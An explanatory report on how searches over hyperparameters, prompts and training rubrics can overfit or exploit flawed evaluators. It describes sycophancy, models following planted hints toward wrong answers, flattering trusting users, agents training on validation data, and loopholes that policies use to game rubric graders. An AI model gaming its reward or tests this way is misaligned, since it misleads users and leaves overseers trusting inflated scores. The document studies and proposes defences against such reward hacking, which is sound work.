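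OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let some users try models early, and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also promised to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. The sycophancy tests address one known flaw. Acting on testers' impressions could also catch problems that nobody has written a test for, but OpenAI doesn't explain how serious testers' concerns must be to outweigh good A/B results. Measuring long-term satisfaction should expose flattery that people grow tired of, though it could miss flattery they continue to enjoy.

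Neither account gives the weights of the reward signals, the A/B results, or any measurement of sycophancy before and after the update. They also omit how many alternative mixes OpenAI tried, so the search pressure is unknown, and we can't tell whether a longer search would have led to a worse choice. OpenAI writes that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Retraining the model without the thumbs-up signal would have tested the role of user feedback, but OpenAI describes no such experiment. Restoring the old version removed all the changes at once, so we can't tell from the recovery which of them was responsible.

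## Evidence from hyperparameter search

Unlike OpenAI, researchers who tune ordinary prediction models often publish how many settings they tried and how well each one performed. Their searches have the same two levels as a search over objectives, so their records show what happens to the true goal as the outer search gets longer.

A *hyperparameter* is a setting that someone fixes before training, such as the learning rate or the size of a network. To choose the settings, a developer typically splits the available data into three parts. The developer trains each candidate model on the *training set* and keeps the configuration whose model makes the fewest errors on the *validation set*. The developer uses the *test set* only at the end, to measure how the chosen model does on new data. Validation error is therefore the evaluator, and the test set is a held-out evaluation. The true goal is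 a low error on new data from the same source, which a large test set measures accurately, whereas the engineer with the walking robots has no comparable measure of the true goal.

Much of this searching is informal. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who try different ways of preparing their data, such as filling in missing values, are also tuning. They often don't realize it, so they don't correct for it and may overstate how well their model works.

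Most hyperparameters affect how a model learns rather than what it learns to optimize. Loss weights are an exception, because they set how much each part of a combined objective counts. A search over loss weights is therefore a search over objectives, and the developer can't use the combined objective to compare the candidates. If training minimizes the error plus w times a penalty for complexity, setting w to zero gives the lowest total, even if the resulting model is useless on new data. The developer needs a separate measure that stays the same for every candidate, usually validation error.

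### Overtuning

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, give a formal definition of a search that goes too far. Let λ*ₜ be the configuration with the lowest validation error after t tries, and let test(λ) be the error of configuration λ on new data. Overtuning after t tries is

test(λ*ₜ) − min test(λ*ₛ), with the minimum over all s ≤ t

It is zero if the current leader generalizes at least as well as every earlier leader. *Relative* overtuning divides this number by the largest improvement in test error that any leader had made over the starting configuration. An invented example:

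| Leader | Validation error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 21% |
| Second | 17% | 18% |
| Third | 15% | 17% |
| Fourth | 14% | 19% |

The fourth leader's test error is 2 points higher than the third's. The search had gained 4 points by the third leader, so it then lost half of that gain, and relative overtuning is 0.5. If the fourth leader's test error were 22%, relative overtuning would be 1.25, and the developer would have done better to keep the first configuration.

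Schneider and colleagues reanalysed the records of seven large tuning studies. They excluded the roughly 38.5% of searches that barely improved test performance, because dividing by a tiny gain makes the relative measure unstable. About 60% of the remaining searches had no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of their gain. In about 10%, the chosen configuration generalized worse than the default or the first one tried. Rates varied widely between studies. One had almost no overtuning, while in two others it affected more than half of the searches and was severe in more than 15%.

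One of the seven studies ran 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each, which allowed a closer look at the causes. Small data sets and flexible models raised the risk of overtuning. The odds with 5,000 examples were about half the odds with 500, and they were five times as high for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, as for a simple linear model. The odds also more than doubled over roughly the first three-quarters of the search and then levelled off.

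That rise is weaker evidence against long searches than it may seem, partly because a search that has tried only one configuration can't overtune by definition. The definition also compares the current leader with the best earlier leader, which the developer could identify only in hindsight. A search can therefore show overtuning even if longer searches give better results on average.

Guided searches did not do clearly worse than random ones. Schneider and colleagues compared random search with two programs that use *Bayesian optimization*, which chooses each new configuration based on earlier scores. Both programs were slightly more likely to overtune, but when they did, the relative loss was about a quarter smaller. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the programs may smooth over some of the noise because they fit a model to all the scores so far.

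The most reliable remedies were using more data and using it better. In five-fold *cross-validation*, the developer divides the data into five parts, trains five models that each leave out a different part, and averages their errors on the omitted parts. Repeating this with five different divisions cut the odds of overtuning by almost 40% compared with a single validation set. Stopping the search early helped only a little. Drawing a new validation split for each configuration helped in one setting but made overtuning slightly worse overall. Schneider and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which setting aside extra data for the final choice made results worse because it left less data for the search.

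### Why reusing the same data can mislead

A validation score is most trustworthy when the developer chose the model without looking at the validation set. In practice, developers usually decide what to try next by looking at earlier validation scores. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, state how much difference this can make. With n validation examples and k models fixed in advance, the largest error among the k scores grows roughly as

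√(log k / n)

If each model can depend on the earlier scores, the error can reach roughly

√(k / n)

For k = 1,000 and n = 10,000, the formulas give 2.6 and 32 percentage points. The formulas omit constant factors, so how fast these figures grow matters more than their exact values. Quadrupling k, the number of models, raises the first figure to 2.9 points and the second to 63.

An artificial example shows where the larger error comes from. Suppose the 10,000 validation examples have yes-or-no labels set by coin tosses, so no model can do better than 50% on new data. A developer submits 1,000 models that guess at random, and the luckiest scores about 51.6%. The developer then reverses the answers of every model that scored below 50% and has all 1,000 models vote on each example. Each model now agrees with the validation labels slightly more often than chance, and voting combines these small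 advantages. The combined model, the only submission that uses earlier scores, gets about 60% on the validation set but still gets 50% on new data.

People can make the same mistake in good faith. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 variables unrelated to the labels. The analyst kept variables that seemed to predict the label in both the training data and a holdout set, and combined 500 of them into one model. The model scored over 63% on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%.

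Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a *reusable holdout*, which puts a program called Thresholdout between the analyst and the holdout data. When the analyst asks for a model's accuracy, the program does the following:

1. It computes the accuracy on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two are close, it returns the training accuracy. The cutoff was about 0.04 in the experiment, with some random noise added.
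3. If they are further apart, it returns the holdout accuracy plus noise, and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The analyst finds out when a model has overfit but learns very little about individual holdout examples, so there is little to exploit. The number of safe questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of them count against the budget. In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%, and the analyst could still find real patterns when Dwork and colleagues added some. *The Ladder* (2015), by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, proposes a similar rule for public contests, where a leaderboard would publish a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best.

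### Contests and rebuilt test sets

Most contests publish ordinary scores without any such protection, but the worst case seldom happens. In Kaggle contests, a public leaderboard shows scores on one part of the test data, and scores on a hidden part decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests. One contest had 35,247 submissions (k) and about 249,000 public examples (n), so √(k/n) would allow an error of about 38 points. Yet even among the best submissions, where overfitting should be greatest, the effects were typically below one point of accuracy. The contests with large gaps mostly had very small test sets or non-random splits. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

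Contestants can still overfit the public leaderboard by tuning their settings to it. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that in a 2014 contest to detect Higgs bosons, the team that led the public leaderboard had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. It finished eighth on the hidden data. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a later study of Kaggle's records, finds that public and hidden scores generally still move together, although the gap is large in some contests.

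In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had reused for about a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The order of the models barely changed, and each point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. If years of tuning to the old images had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

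The lack of overfitting on ImageNet may be partly because it has 1,000 possible labels, so knowing that an answer is wrong reveals little about which of the other 999 is right. When Feldman and colleagues tried to overfit to ImageNet, their best attack gained only about 3 points from 5,000 queries.

Another explanation is that good configurations are simple. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this with AI agents that tuned models on eight tasks, sometimes over several hundred attempts. Validation and held-out scores stayed close. The agents did as well when they learned only whether each new model beat the previous best. In 38 of 41 cases, a fresh agent given the training data and a description of the configuration in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) came within 5% of the original validation result or beat it. A description that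 short can hold little information about particular validation examples.

The better-or-not feedback also limits how far a model's validation score can be from its true accuracy. Suppose an agent makes at most 50 attempts and stops after seven improvements. The improvements can fall among the attempts in about 14 million ways, so the feedback could lead the agent to at most that many different models. The limit on the error depends on the logarithm of that number. With 5,000 validation examples, the seventh model's score is within 4.7 points of its true accuracy, at 95% confidence.

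Bertran and colleagues also made the agents overfit. They gave the agents the validation examples and told them to maximize validation accuracy "at all costs". For several tasks, they also shrank the validation set or added errors to the labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples. A fresh agent could not reproduce these gains from a short description. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the instruction mattered compared with access to the validation examples.

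In one of the eight tasks, the agents trained a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, so they were choosing how to build an objective. They did not overfit under ordinary feedback. But the evaluator scored the reward model's predictions, not the behaviour of a policy trained on it, so the result covers only part of the outer search.

Earlier AI agents seemed to overfit in Kaggle-style contests. Choosing their final entries by test score instead of validation score would have raised the share that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin et al., 2026) attributes this gap to unreliable evaluation rather than memorized data. Agents had reported their own scores, sometimes with bugs that inflated them, and random differences between data splits had let weaker entries win. In the AIRA2 system, a separate program scores every entry on the same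 hidden examples, and the final entry is chosen by its score on another set that plays no part in the search. Searching longer improved AIRA2's average contest ranking, from the 81.5th percentile after 24 hours to the 83.1st after 72.

### Leaderboards with several scores

Language-model leaderboards usually report many scores, and people who weight them differently will disagree about which model is best. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) proves that this can make a leaderboard much easier to overfit. If the number of criteria is fixed, the test set needs to grow only with log k, where k is the number of submissions, to keep the best scores accurate in the worst case. If the number of criteria grows in proportion to log k, the test set has to grow with √k. With more criteria, more models can be the best by some measure, so more submissions reveal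 information about the hidden examples.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked saved copies of four real leaderboards. Their program submitted thousands of "routers", each of which sends every question to one of two existing models at random. It then combined the promising routers by majority vote, much like the coin-toss example. When the leaderboard reported only new records in the overall score, the final router ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 48.5% of trials. This rose to 95.2% when the leaderboard reported each router's separate task scores unless an earlier submission had scored at least as high on every task. The final router did not rank first on the held-out questions in any trial.

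These were deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this problem occurs in ordinary development. The problem could matter for a search over objectives, because a company that compares mixes of reward signals also looks at many test results. The reassuring Kaggle results come from contests with a single score.

A more basic problem is that models can be trained on published test answers. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes small models trained directly on public test sets. One of them beat the best model on the HELM leaderboard in nine of ten categories, scoring 99.9% against 75.7% on legal questions. Collecting more questions would not help if their answers were public too.

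### Sampling noise and blind spots

Most of the errors in these studies come from sampling. A model with a true accuracy of 80% will typically score within about 1.8 points of that on 500 random examples, and within about 0.18 points on 50,000. Larger data sets and cross-validation reduce overtuning because they reduce this sampling error. More data of the same kind does not shrink a blind spot in the evaluator, so the low rates of overtuning are weak evidence about how often a search will exploit one.

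More data can even make the choice worse. The engineer's reward D scored 90 on video and reward C scored 80, although D produced the worse walker. Suppose those are long-run averages, and scores for single videos vary around them with a standard deviation of 10. If she films each robot once, she picks D about 76% of the time. With four videos of each, she picks it 92% of the time, and with 25 she almost always does, because averaging more videos reduces the noise that sometimes led her to the better robot.

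A systematic error can change the choice only if it affects some candidates more than others. The original ImageNet test set overstated accuracy on the new images by more than 10 points, but by similar amounts for nearly all models, so their ranking stayed largely the same. The error in the video score affects the choice because it favours one robot over the other.

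## Evidence from prompt search

Hyperparameter searches mostly show the effects of noise. Searches over system prompts, the standing instructions given to a language model, also show what happens when the evaluator rewards the wrong thing. A developer who wants better answers without retraining the model can try many system prompts and keep the one whose answers score highest.

A system prompt acts as an objective in that it tells a fixed model what to aim for. "Give the correct answer" and "give the answer the user hopes for" set different goals for the same network. But a prompt also carries methods, such as checking the arithmetic twice, and facts, such as a list of tax rates. There is also no inner optimization, because the model can follow a new prompt at once, with no change to its weights. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) treats the prompt and the weights as two sets of parameters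 that a developer can adjust to raise the same score. On that view, searching for a prompt is a substitute for training rather than a level above it. Still, as in an outer search, an evaluator scores the behaviour that each prompt produces, and the scores determine which prompt is kept.

### How GEPA works

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, uses one language model to do the tasks and another to rewrite its prompt. A search goes like this:

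1. GEPA starts a pool with one simple prompt and scores it on a set of validation tasks.
2. It picks a prompt from the pool and runs the first model with it on a small batch of training tasks.
3. The second model reads the prompt, the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, and writes a revised prompt.
4. The first model repeats the batch with the revised prompt. If the average score rises, GEPA scores the new prompt on the validation tasks and adds it to the pool.
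5. GEPA repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has used up its budget of runs, then returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

In step 2, GEPA takes the prompts that have the best score on at least one validation task, drops any that another prompt matches or beats on every task, and samples from the rest, which form the *Pareto frontier*. It is more likely to pick a prompt that leads on more tasks, but it doesn't always pick the overall leader. Suppose prompt P scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 on four tasks, Q scores 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, and R scores 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3. GEPA picks P three-quarters of the time and Q the rest. It never picks R, which leads on no task, even though R has a higher average than Q. Picking Q can help because it may contain an idea for the fourth task that P lacks.

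On six benchmarks, GEPA raised the average test score of a small model, Qwen3 8B, from 45.2 to 54.9. Reinforcement learning reached 48.9 with about six times as many runs. But on a test of following instructions, two variants of GEPA returned prompts that scored below the starting prompt's 36.9. The variant that also merges parts of different prompts scored 28.2, and the one that always revises the current best prompt scored 30.4. Both searches overtuned, since the starting prompt was in the pool and each returned prompt must have at least matched it in validation, yet scored lower on the test.

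### Rewards with planted flaws

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, used the prompt optimizer GEPA to raise deliberately flawed scores. They built three environments, each with a *proxy reward* that guided the search and a *true reward* that the search did not use. The proxy reward is the evaluator, and the true reward represents the true goal. Qwen3-30B-A3B did the tasks, and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote its prompts.

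In *Hinted MMLU*, the model answers multiple-choice questions. Half of them come with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a black square beside it or a fake grading program that names it. The model gets the proxy reward for choosing the hinted answer if there is a hint and the correct answer otherwise. It always gets the true reward for choosing the correct answer.

In *Targeted Sycophancy*, a simulated user asks about a delusional idea, and notes on past conversations show whether the user trusts AI blindly or checks what it says. The proxy reward is high when the model agrees with a trusting user or gives a sceptical user a sensible reply. The true reward is high when the model gives either user a sensible reply.

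In *Word Chain*, the model links two words through common phrases, as in ROCK → ROLL → DICE, and then must list reasons why each link might be invalid. A language model grades the whole response, so admitting a weak link can lower the score. The true reward is the average of a grade for the chain with the commentary removed and a mark for criticism that the model doesn't immediately take back.

Searching generally lowered the true reward and made hacking more common. The prompts with the highest proxy rewards scored as follows:

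| Environment | Proxy reward | True reward | Hacking rate, where hacking was possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU (best prompt for each of six hint types) | 0.86–0.90 | 0.38–0.40 | 94–100% |
| Targeted Sycophancy | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word Chain | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

Simple arithmetic explains the first row. Suppose the model can answer 78% of the questions correctly. If it follows every hint, its proxy reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.78 = 0.89, and its true reward is 0.5 × 0.78 = 0.39. If it ignores the hints, its true reward is 0.78, but its proxy reward is only about 0.4. A prompt that makes the model follow hints therefore scores higher on the proxy than any prompt that makes it answer honestly, so a search that finds a hint-following prompt will keep it. The same trade-off between proxy and true reward applied to the learners that stopped their car on the highway ramp.

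Biddulph and Carroll planted these exploits and chose ones that were easy to carry out, so their results don't show how often real evaluators contain similar exploits. In three of the four versions of GEPA they ran, they told the rewriting model to look for reward hacks, because the models seemed reluctant to suggest any. All the prompts in the table came from runs with this instruction, and five of the eight came from runs that also showed the rewriting model high-scoring responses by a model already trained on the flawed reward.

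Without the request, GEPA still found the exploit readily in Hinted MMLU. It did so much less often in the other two environments, where only one of nine runs in each produced prompts with a hacking rate above 60%. The evaluator and the budget were the same with and without the request, so the difference came from what the rewriting model proposed. DrEureka's safety prompt also worked by changing the proposals.

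The searches were also short. Each had a budget of 1,000 scored runs, enough for roughly 13 to 47 rewrites, depending on how many reach the validation stage. Reinforcement learning used 20 to 160 times as many runs and in two environments earned a higher proxy reward than any prompt. The low hacking rates without the request might therefore rise in a longer search.

### Prompts that fit one judge

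Prompt searches can also go wrong in ordinary use. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes several months of automated prompt searches for reviewing contracts and code. In one project, a language model rated code repositories from 1 to 5, and a second model rewrote the first one's instructions to bring its ratings closer to those of senior engineers. Such a judge's prompt is close to being a full objective, because other systems may then be optimized for the judge's scores.

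With the tuned prompt, the judge matched the reference rating exactly on 80% of the 15 repositories used in tuning, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If it matched on the same 12 of those 15 both times, it matched on 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Part of the drop may come from a difference in the reference ratings. Engineers rated only the 15, and a different model, tuned to match the engineers, rated the other 39, so the 41% measures agreement with that model rather than with people.

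Four rounds of rewriting the instructions with stricter definitions and extra checks left agreement on the full set between 43% and 46%, no better than the original prompt. Making the judge write its reasons before its rating then raised agreement from 43% to 52%, a gain of five repositories, without changing the scoring criteria.

In an early prototype of the same project, a search found a flaw that nobody had planted. The rewriting model replaced all the scoring criteria with a placeholder. The judge then produced text without any ratings, and the software silently filled in a 3 for every rating. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the judge's 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the search kept the prompt with no criteria.

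In a contract project, the search found words that raised a judge's scores for explanations and added them to every answer. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system found no more defects than before. This example comes from one engineer's accounts of selected failures, which don't show how common such failures are. In Wahi's largest project, scores improved almost equally on the 81 cases used for the search and the 19 held out, though the held-out gain was only two cases.

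Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, measured the gap between validation and test scores with a much larger test. They used GEPA to optimize the prompt for a system that searches documents and writes reports with citations, which other language models grade. The optimization used 24 training and 24 validation tasks, and the test used 500 tasks on other topics. The winning prompt raised the validation score from 0.67 to 0.87, but the test score only from 0.70 to 0.78.

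Nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of memorized answers to training questions, but these didn't raise scores even on the questions they came from. Lumer and colleagues instead attribute the gap to selection on a small validation set with a noisy judge. Comparing only seven prompts, including the original, was enough to exaggerate the gain. The part of the gain that carried over to the test also appeared under a judge from another model family, which suggests that it didn't depend on one judge's quirks. When the researchers gave the rewriting model a single overall score instead of separate feedback on each aspect of the citations, the winning prompts did worse than the original on new topics, though they ran each setting only twice.

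A prompt can also suit one judge better than another. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tuned prompts for answering Swiss law exam questions, using feedback from either a strict judge, DeepSeek-V3, or a lenient one, Qwen3-32B. Both judges then scored the answers to 2,541 new questions. The table gives the gain over the original prompt on a 100-point scale.

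| Model answering | Strict judge's score: tuned on strict | Strict judge's score: tuned on lenient | Lenient judge's score: tuned on lenient | Lenient judge's score: tuned on strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.4 | 7.2 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.7 | 3.9 | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.0 | 12.1 | 6.7 | 5.8 |

Every prompt scored higher under both judges after tuning, so none of these searches exploited its own judge at the other's expense. Prompts tuned on the strict judge gained less under the lenient judge than prompts tuned on the lenient judge did. In three cases out of four, the prompts tuned on the lenient judge did better than the others even under the strict judge. Elganayni and colleagues think the strict judge's criticisms led to narrow rules about particular cases, whereas the lenient judge's comments led to advice that suits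 most questions. With only two judges, the difference could come from something other than strictness. No lawyer graded the answers, so both judges may have rewarded the same faults.

Two further comparisons are more reassuring. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025), a search method's prompts beat a rival method's according to the judge that guided the search. Judges from other model families scored the same answers and also favored the first method's prompts. *SPLICE* (2026) tuned judges' instructions to match human ratings of chatbot answers. Three methods that built on earlier candidates improved average agreement with those ratings on validation data, while a method that kept the best of several candidates scored below the starting prompt. In that case, using earlier results to guide the search did no detectable harm on the validation data.

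### Reading and editing the winner

A developer can read a prompt before using it. In a blog post, *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph argues that any strategy GEPA learns has to appear in the prompt, since nothing else about the model changes. Reinforcement learning stores what a model learns in billions of weights, which nobody can read this way. Developers can read the reasoning a trained model writes before it answers, but a model can agree with a user or copy a hinted answer without mentioning it there.

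For responses that used an exploit, Biddulph and Carroll had a judge model check whether the prompt, or the trained model's written reasoning, expressed an intention to use it. Among models that hacked often, prompts expressed this intention more consistently than the reasoning did in all three environments. In Word Chain, prompts from runs that asked for reward hacks stated the exploit in 93% of these cases, while the reasoning of trained models stated it in 1%. In the one run that hacked often without that request, prompts stated it in 32%. So prompts may be easier to monitor partly because the rewriting model had been told to spell out the exploits.

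The figures also depend on the judge. In Targeted Sycophancy, the main judge, GPT-5, found that the trained models with the highest hacking rates stated the exploit in their reasoning in 45% of cases. A second judge, Claude Opus 5, would have put this at about 75%, which is still below the figure for prompts. The two judges disagreed about 18% of the reasoning samples and 4% of the prompts. Reasoning often describes doing something suspicious without giving the motive, while a prompt usually contains a direct instruction, such as picking any option marked with a black square.

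A developer can also delete such an instruction, whereas a trained model's reasoning offers nothing to delete. Biddulph and Carroll had Gemini 3 Pro edit the winning prompts in place of a human. When they told it which exploit to remove, the true reward rose and hacking fell in all three environments. They then repeated the editing with only a general definition of reward hacking. This worked about as well in Hinted MMLU and Targeted Sycophancy, but not in Word Chain:

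| Word Chain prompts | True reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 0.39 | 47% |
| Edited with a description of the exploit | 0.49 | 25% |
| Edited with a general definition only | 0.41 | 43% |

When given the general definition, the editor left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique". That instruction looks harmless unless you know that every user asks for criticism, and the editor didn't have that information. An editor, human or machine, needs to know what the designers want in order to recognize a departure from it. Editing also cut one Hinted MMLU prompt down to a single sentence about the format of the answer.

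Reading the prompts would have exposed several of the other failures too. Wahi's winning prompt had a placeholder where the criteria should be, which a human review caught. The memorized answers in Lumer and colleagues' prompt are just as easy to spot. Some prompts are harder to check because they run to thousands of words, but Biddulph and Carroll could cut theirs to less than half their length while keeping at least 95% of the proxy reward. The exploit was explicit in the shortened prompts as often as in the full ones.

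This safeguard is weaker for reward functions, even though they are also readable. Reward D contained no sign of the dragged leg, which appeared only when a robot trained on it. A prompt is given to a model that is already trained, so the model usually won't use an exploit unless the search writes it into the prompt. The exception is an exploit that the model uses without being prompted to. In an early version of Word Chain, the model seldom criticized its own answers under any prompt, so the optimized prompts didn't have to discourage self-criticism.

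Biddulph and Carroll also found a few prompts that led to hacking indirectly. One told the model never to use a weak link and always to make the chain three words long, and the model typically used a weak link without mentioning the weakness. Another, left over after editing, described the model as a "logic engine" that works with a grading script, and the model copied the script's answer more often. Biddulph and Carroll expect a careful reader to notice such oddities. That seems likely when a person checks one finished prompt, but less likely when the check is part of the search. A program that kept rewriting a prompt until it passed inspection would tend to keep these indirect prompts, because the explicit ones would fail.

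## Rubrics and training methods chosen by AI systems

A rubric is a list of criteria that a model uses to grade answers during training. It is as easy to read as a prompt, but it influences the model being trained through training, as a reward function does. In 2026, several groups let AI systems rewrite rubrics or choose training methods. Some of these systems look for criteria that the model being trained has exploited and repair them, so the outer search counteracts reward hacking.

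### How a rubric becomes a reward

Rubrics suit tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check whether an answer is right. Each prompt has its own list of criteria, and a language model called the *verifier* marks each one as met or not met. In the simplest version, the reward for an answer is

r = criteria met / total criteria

The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. A single wrong mark can therefore reverse the effect of training on an answer. Suppose four answers score 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8 on a rubric with five criteria. The last answer is above the average of 0.7, so training makes it more likely. If one of its marks was given by mistake, its correct score is 0.6, which is below the corrected average of 0.65, so training should have made it less likely.

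Some rubrics omit important criteria. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of France. The rubric checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

The verifier can also credit a response for something it doesn't contain. In an example from Fan and Yoon's *MetaRubric* (2026), a patient asks how often to attend checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only remarks that guidelines differ between regions, but the verifier marks the criterion as met.

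To find out how common this is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit and deleted the content that the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When Fan and Yoon deleted only generic statements, the two models gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, so removing the required content reduced credit much less than it should have. They also trained a model using each verifier. The reward rose during training, while the scores from a panel of three stronger models fell.

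### Three ways to repair a rubric

*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) revises rubrics at every training step. GPT-4.1 first writes a good reference answer to each prompt, called an *anchor*. After the policy writes its own answers, a judge model compares the highest-scoring one with the anchor. If the policy met a criterion through a loophole, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a ban on the loophole. Otherwise, it turns the most important difference in quality between the two answers into a sharper criterion. The focus on the top-scoring answer follows Zhang and colleagues' argument that accuracy matters most at the top of the scale.

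In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only a script, and the policy wrote Python code. The judge then added a criterion that required a broadcast script and ruled out a programming script. An answer that breaks such a ban gets zero reward. If the ban were just another criterion, an answer that broke it but met ten others would still score 10/11, or 0.91.

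Li and colleagues trained a small model for 300 steps and had Gemini 3 Pro compare its answers with GPT-4.1's anchors. Under fixed rubrics, the model's win rate peaked around step 100 and then declined. Adding two general criteria against reward hacking delayed the decline until about step 220. Under CARE, the win rate was still rising late in training and reached 47%. The model trained with CARE scored 10.7 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, compared with 2.0 for the one trained on fixed rubrics. The difference was smaller on InfoBench, which tests instruction following, where the scores were 83.9 and 81.2.

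The repairs depended heavily on the anchor. People agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions about reward hacking when it could see an anchor, but only 67.1% when it couldn't. In a test of the repair process without the sharpening, the model scored 82.9 on InfoBench with anchors and 77.4 without them. Fixed rubrics gave a score of 81.2, so repairs by an unreliable judge were worse than no repairs.

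Sharpening without repairs worked well at first, but the win rate peaked around step 200 and then fell. Li and colleagues can't tell whether the original criteria or the new ones were at fault. New criteria can have loopholes too. For example, a sharpened criterion on how music affects plant growth requires at least two named studies, and a policy could meet it by inventing two unless the verifier checks that they exist.

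In MetaRubric, a model rewrites unclear criteria at the end of each training stage, based on the policy's recent answers. A revision takes effect only if it increases agreement with a reference panel on held-out answers and a separate review confirms that the requirement still means the same thing. MetaRubric also gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy often fails. To prevent credit for missing content, the verifier separately marks whether the answer meets the criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether evidence supports it, and only the lowest mark counts.

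Fan and Yoon tested three models on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with known answers. After training with MetaRubric, the models scored 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 points higher than after standard training with a fixed rubric. These scores don't depend on a judge's opinion, so they are strong evidence of a real improvement. However, the rubric revisions may explain only part of the gain, because other learning algorithms came close without them. For the first two models, the best of these algorithms scored 76.6 on each, while MetaRubric scored 78.4 and 76.8. Fan and Yoon ran each configuration only once.

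Fan and Yoon also trained a fresh copy of the model on the final rubric for a set of health conversations, with no further revisions. The copy scored 9.04, barely above the untrained model's 8.83 and far below the 13.02 from the full process. Standard training on the original rubric had given 10.56. If these runs are comparable, the final rubric was a worse objective for a new model than the one it replaced. Fan and Yoon suggest that its criteria target the errors the policy was making late in training. If so, the rubric is overfit, like some of the rewards in Hungry-Thirsty.

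RubricArmor repairs the rubric before any training. An attacker model writes an answer that gets full marks despite a serious flaw, and a quality judge confirms the flaw. Another agent then revises the rubric. The revision is accepted if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewer approves the new wording. The process stops after seven rounds, or sooner if three in a row produce no accepted revision.

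Yang and colleagues measured how often each rubric gave the better of two answers a higher score. RubricArmor's rubrics did so 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Policies trained on RubricArmor's rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, though by less than a point in eight of those 13. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing out an actual bad answer.

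Accuracy rose quickly over the first rounds of attack and repair and then levelled off, with no sign of a decline by round eight. The repairs did not use the answer pairs, so accuracy was a held-out measure, and a longer search did not visibly harm it.

### Who judges the repairs

These systems all judge a rubric revision by its effect on individual answers, whereas Eureka trained a separate policy on every candidate reward program. Judging answers takes far less compute, but it makes the result depend on the models doing the judging.

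| System | What triggers a revision | What decides whether it takes effect | What graded the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | Comparing the top-scoring answer with an anchor | The judge that wrote it | Gemini 3 Pro and benchmarks |
| MetaRubric | The policy's answers in the latest stage | A reference panel and a separate review | Known answers on PubMedQA, GPT-5.5 elsewhere |
| RubricArmor | A flawed answer with full marks | The verifier and a reviewer | Labelled answer pairs, then GPT-4.1 |

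CARE's judge is the least independent. The same model, Qwen2.5-72B, grades the answers, looks for loopholes and writes the repairs, so it may miss the same problem in all three roles. Comparison with the anchor adds outside information but is unlikely to reveal a flaw that the anchor shares.

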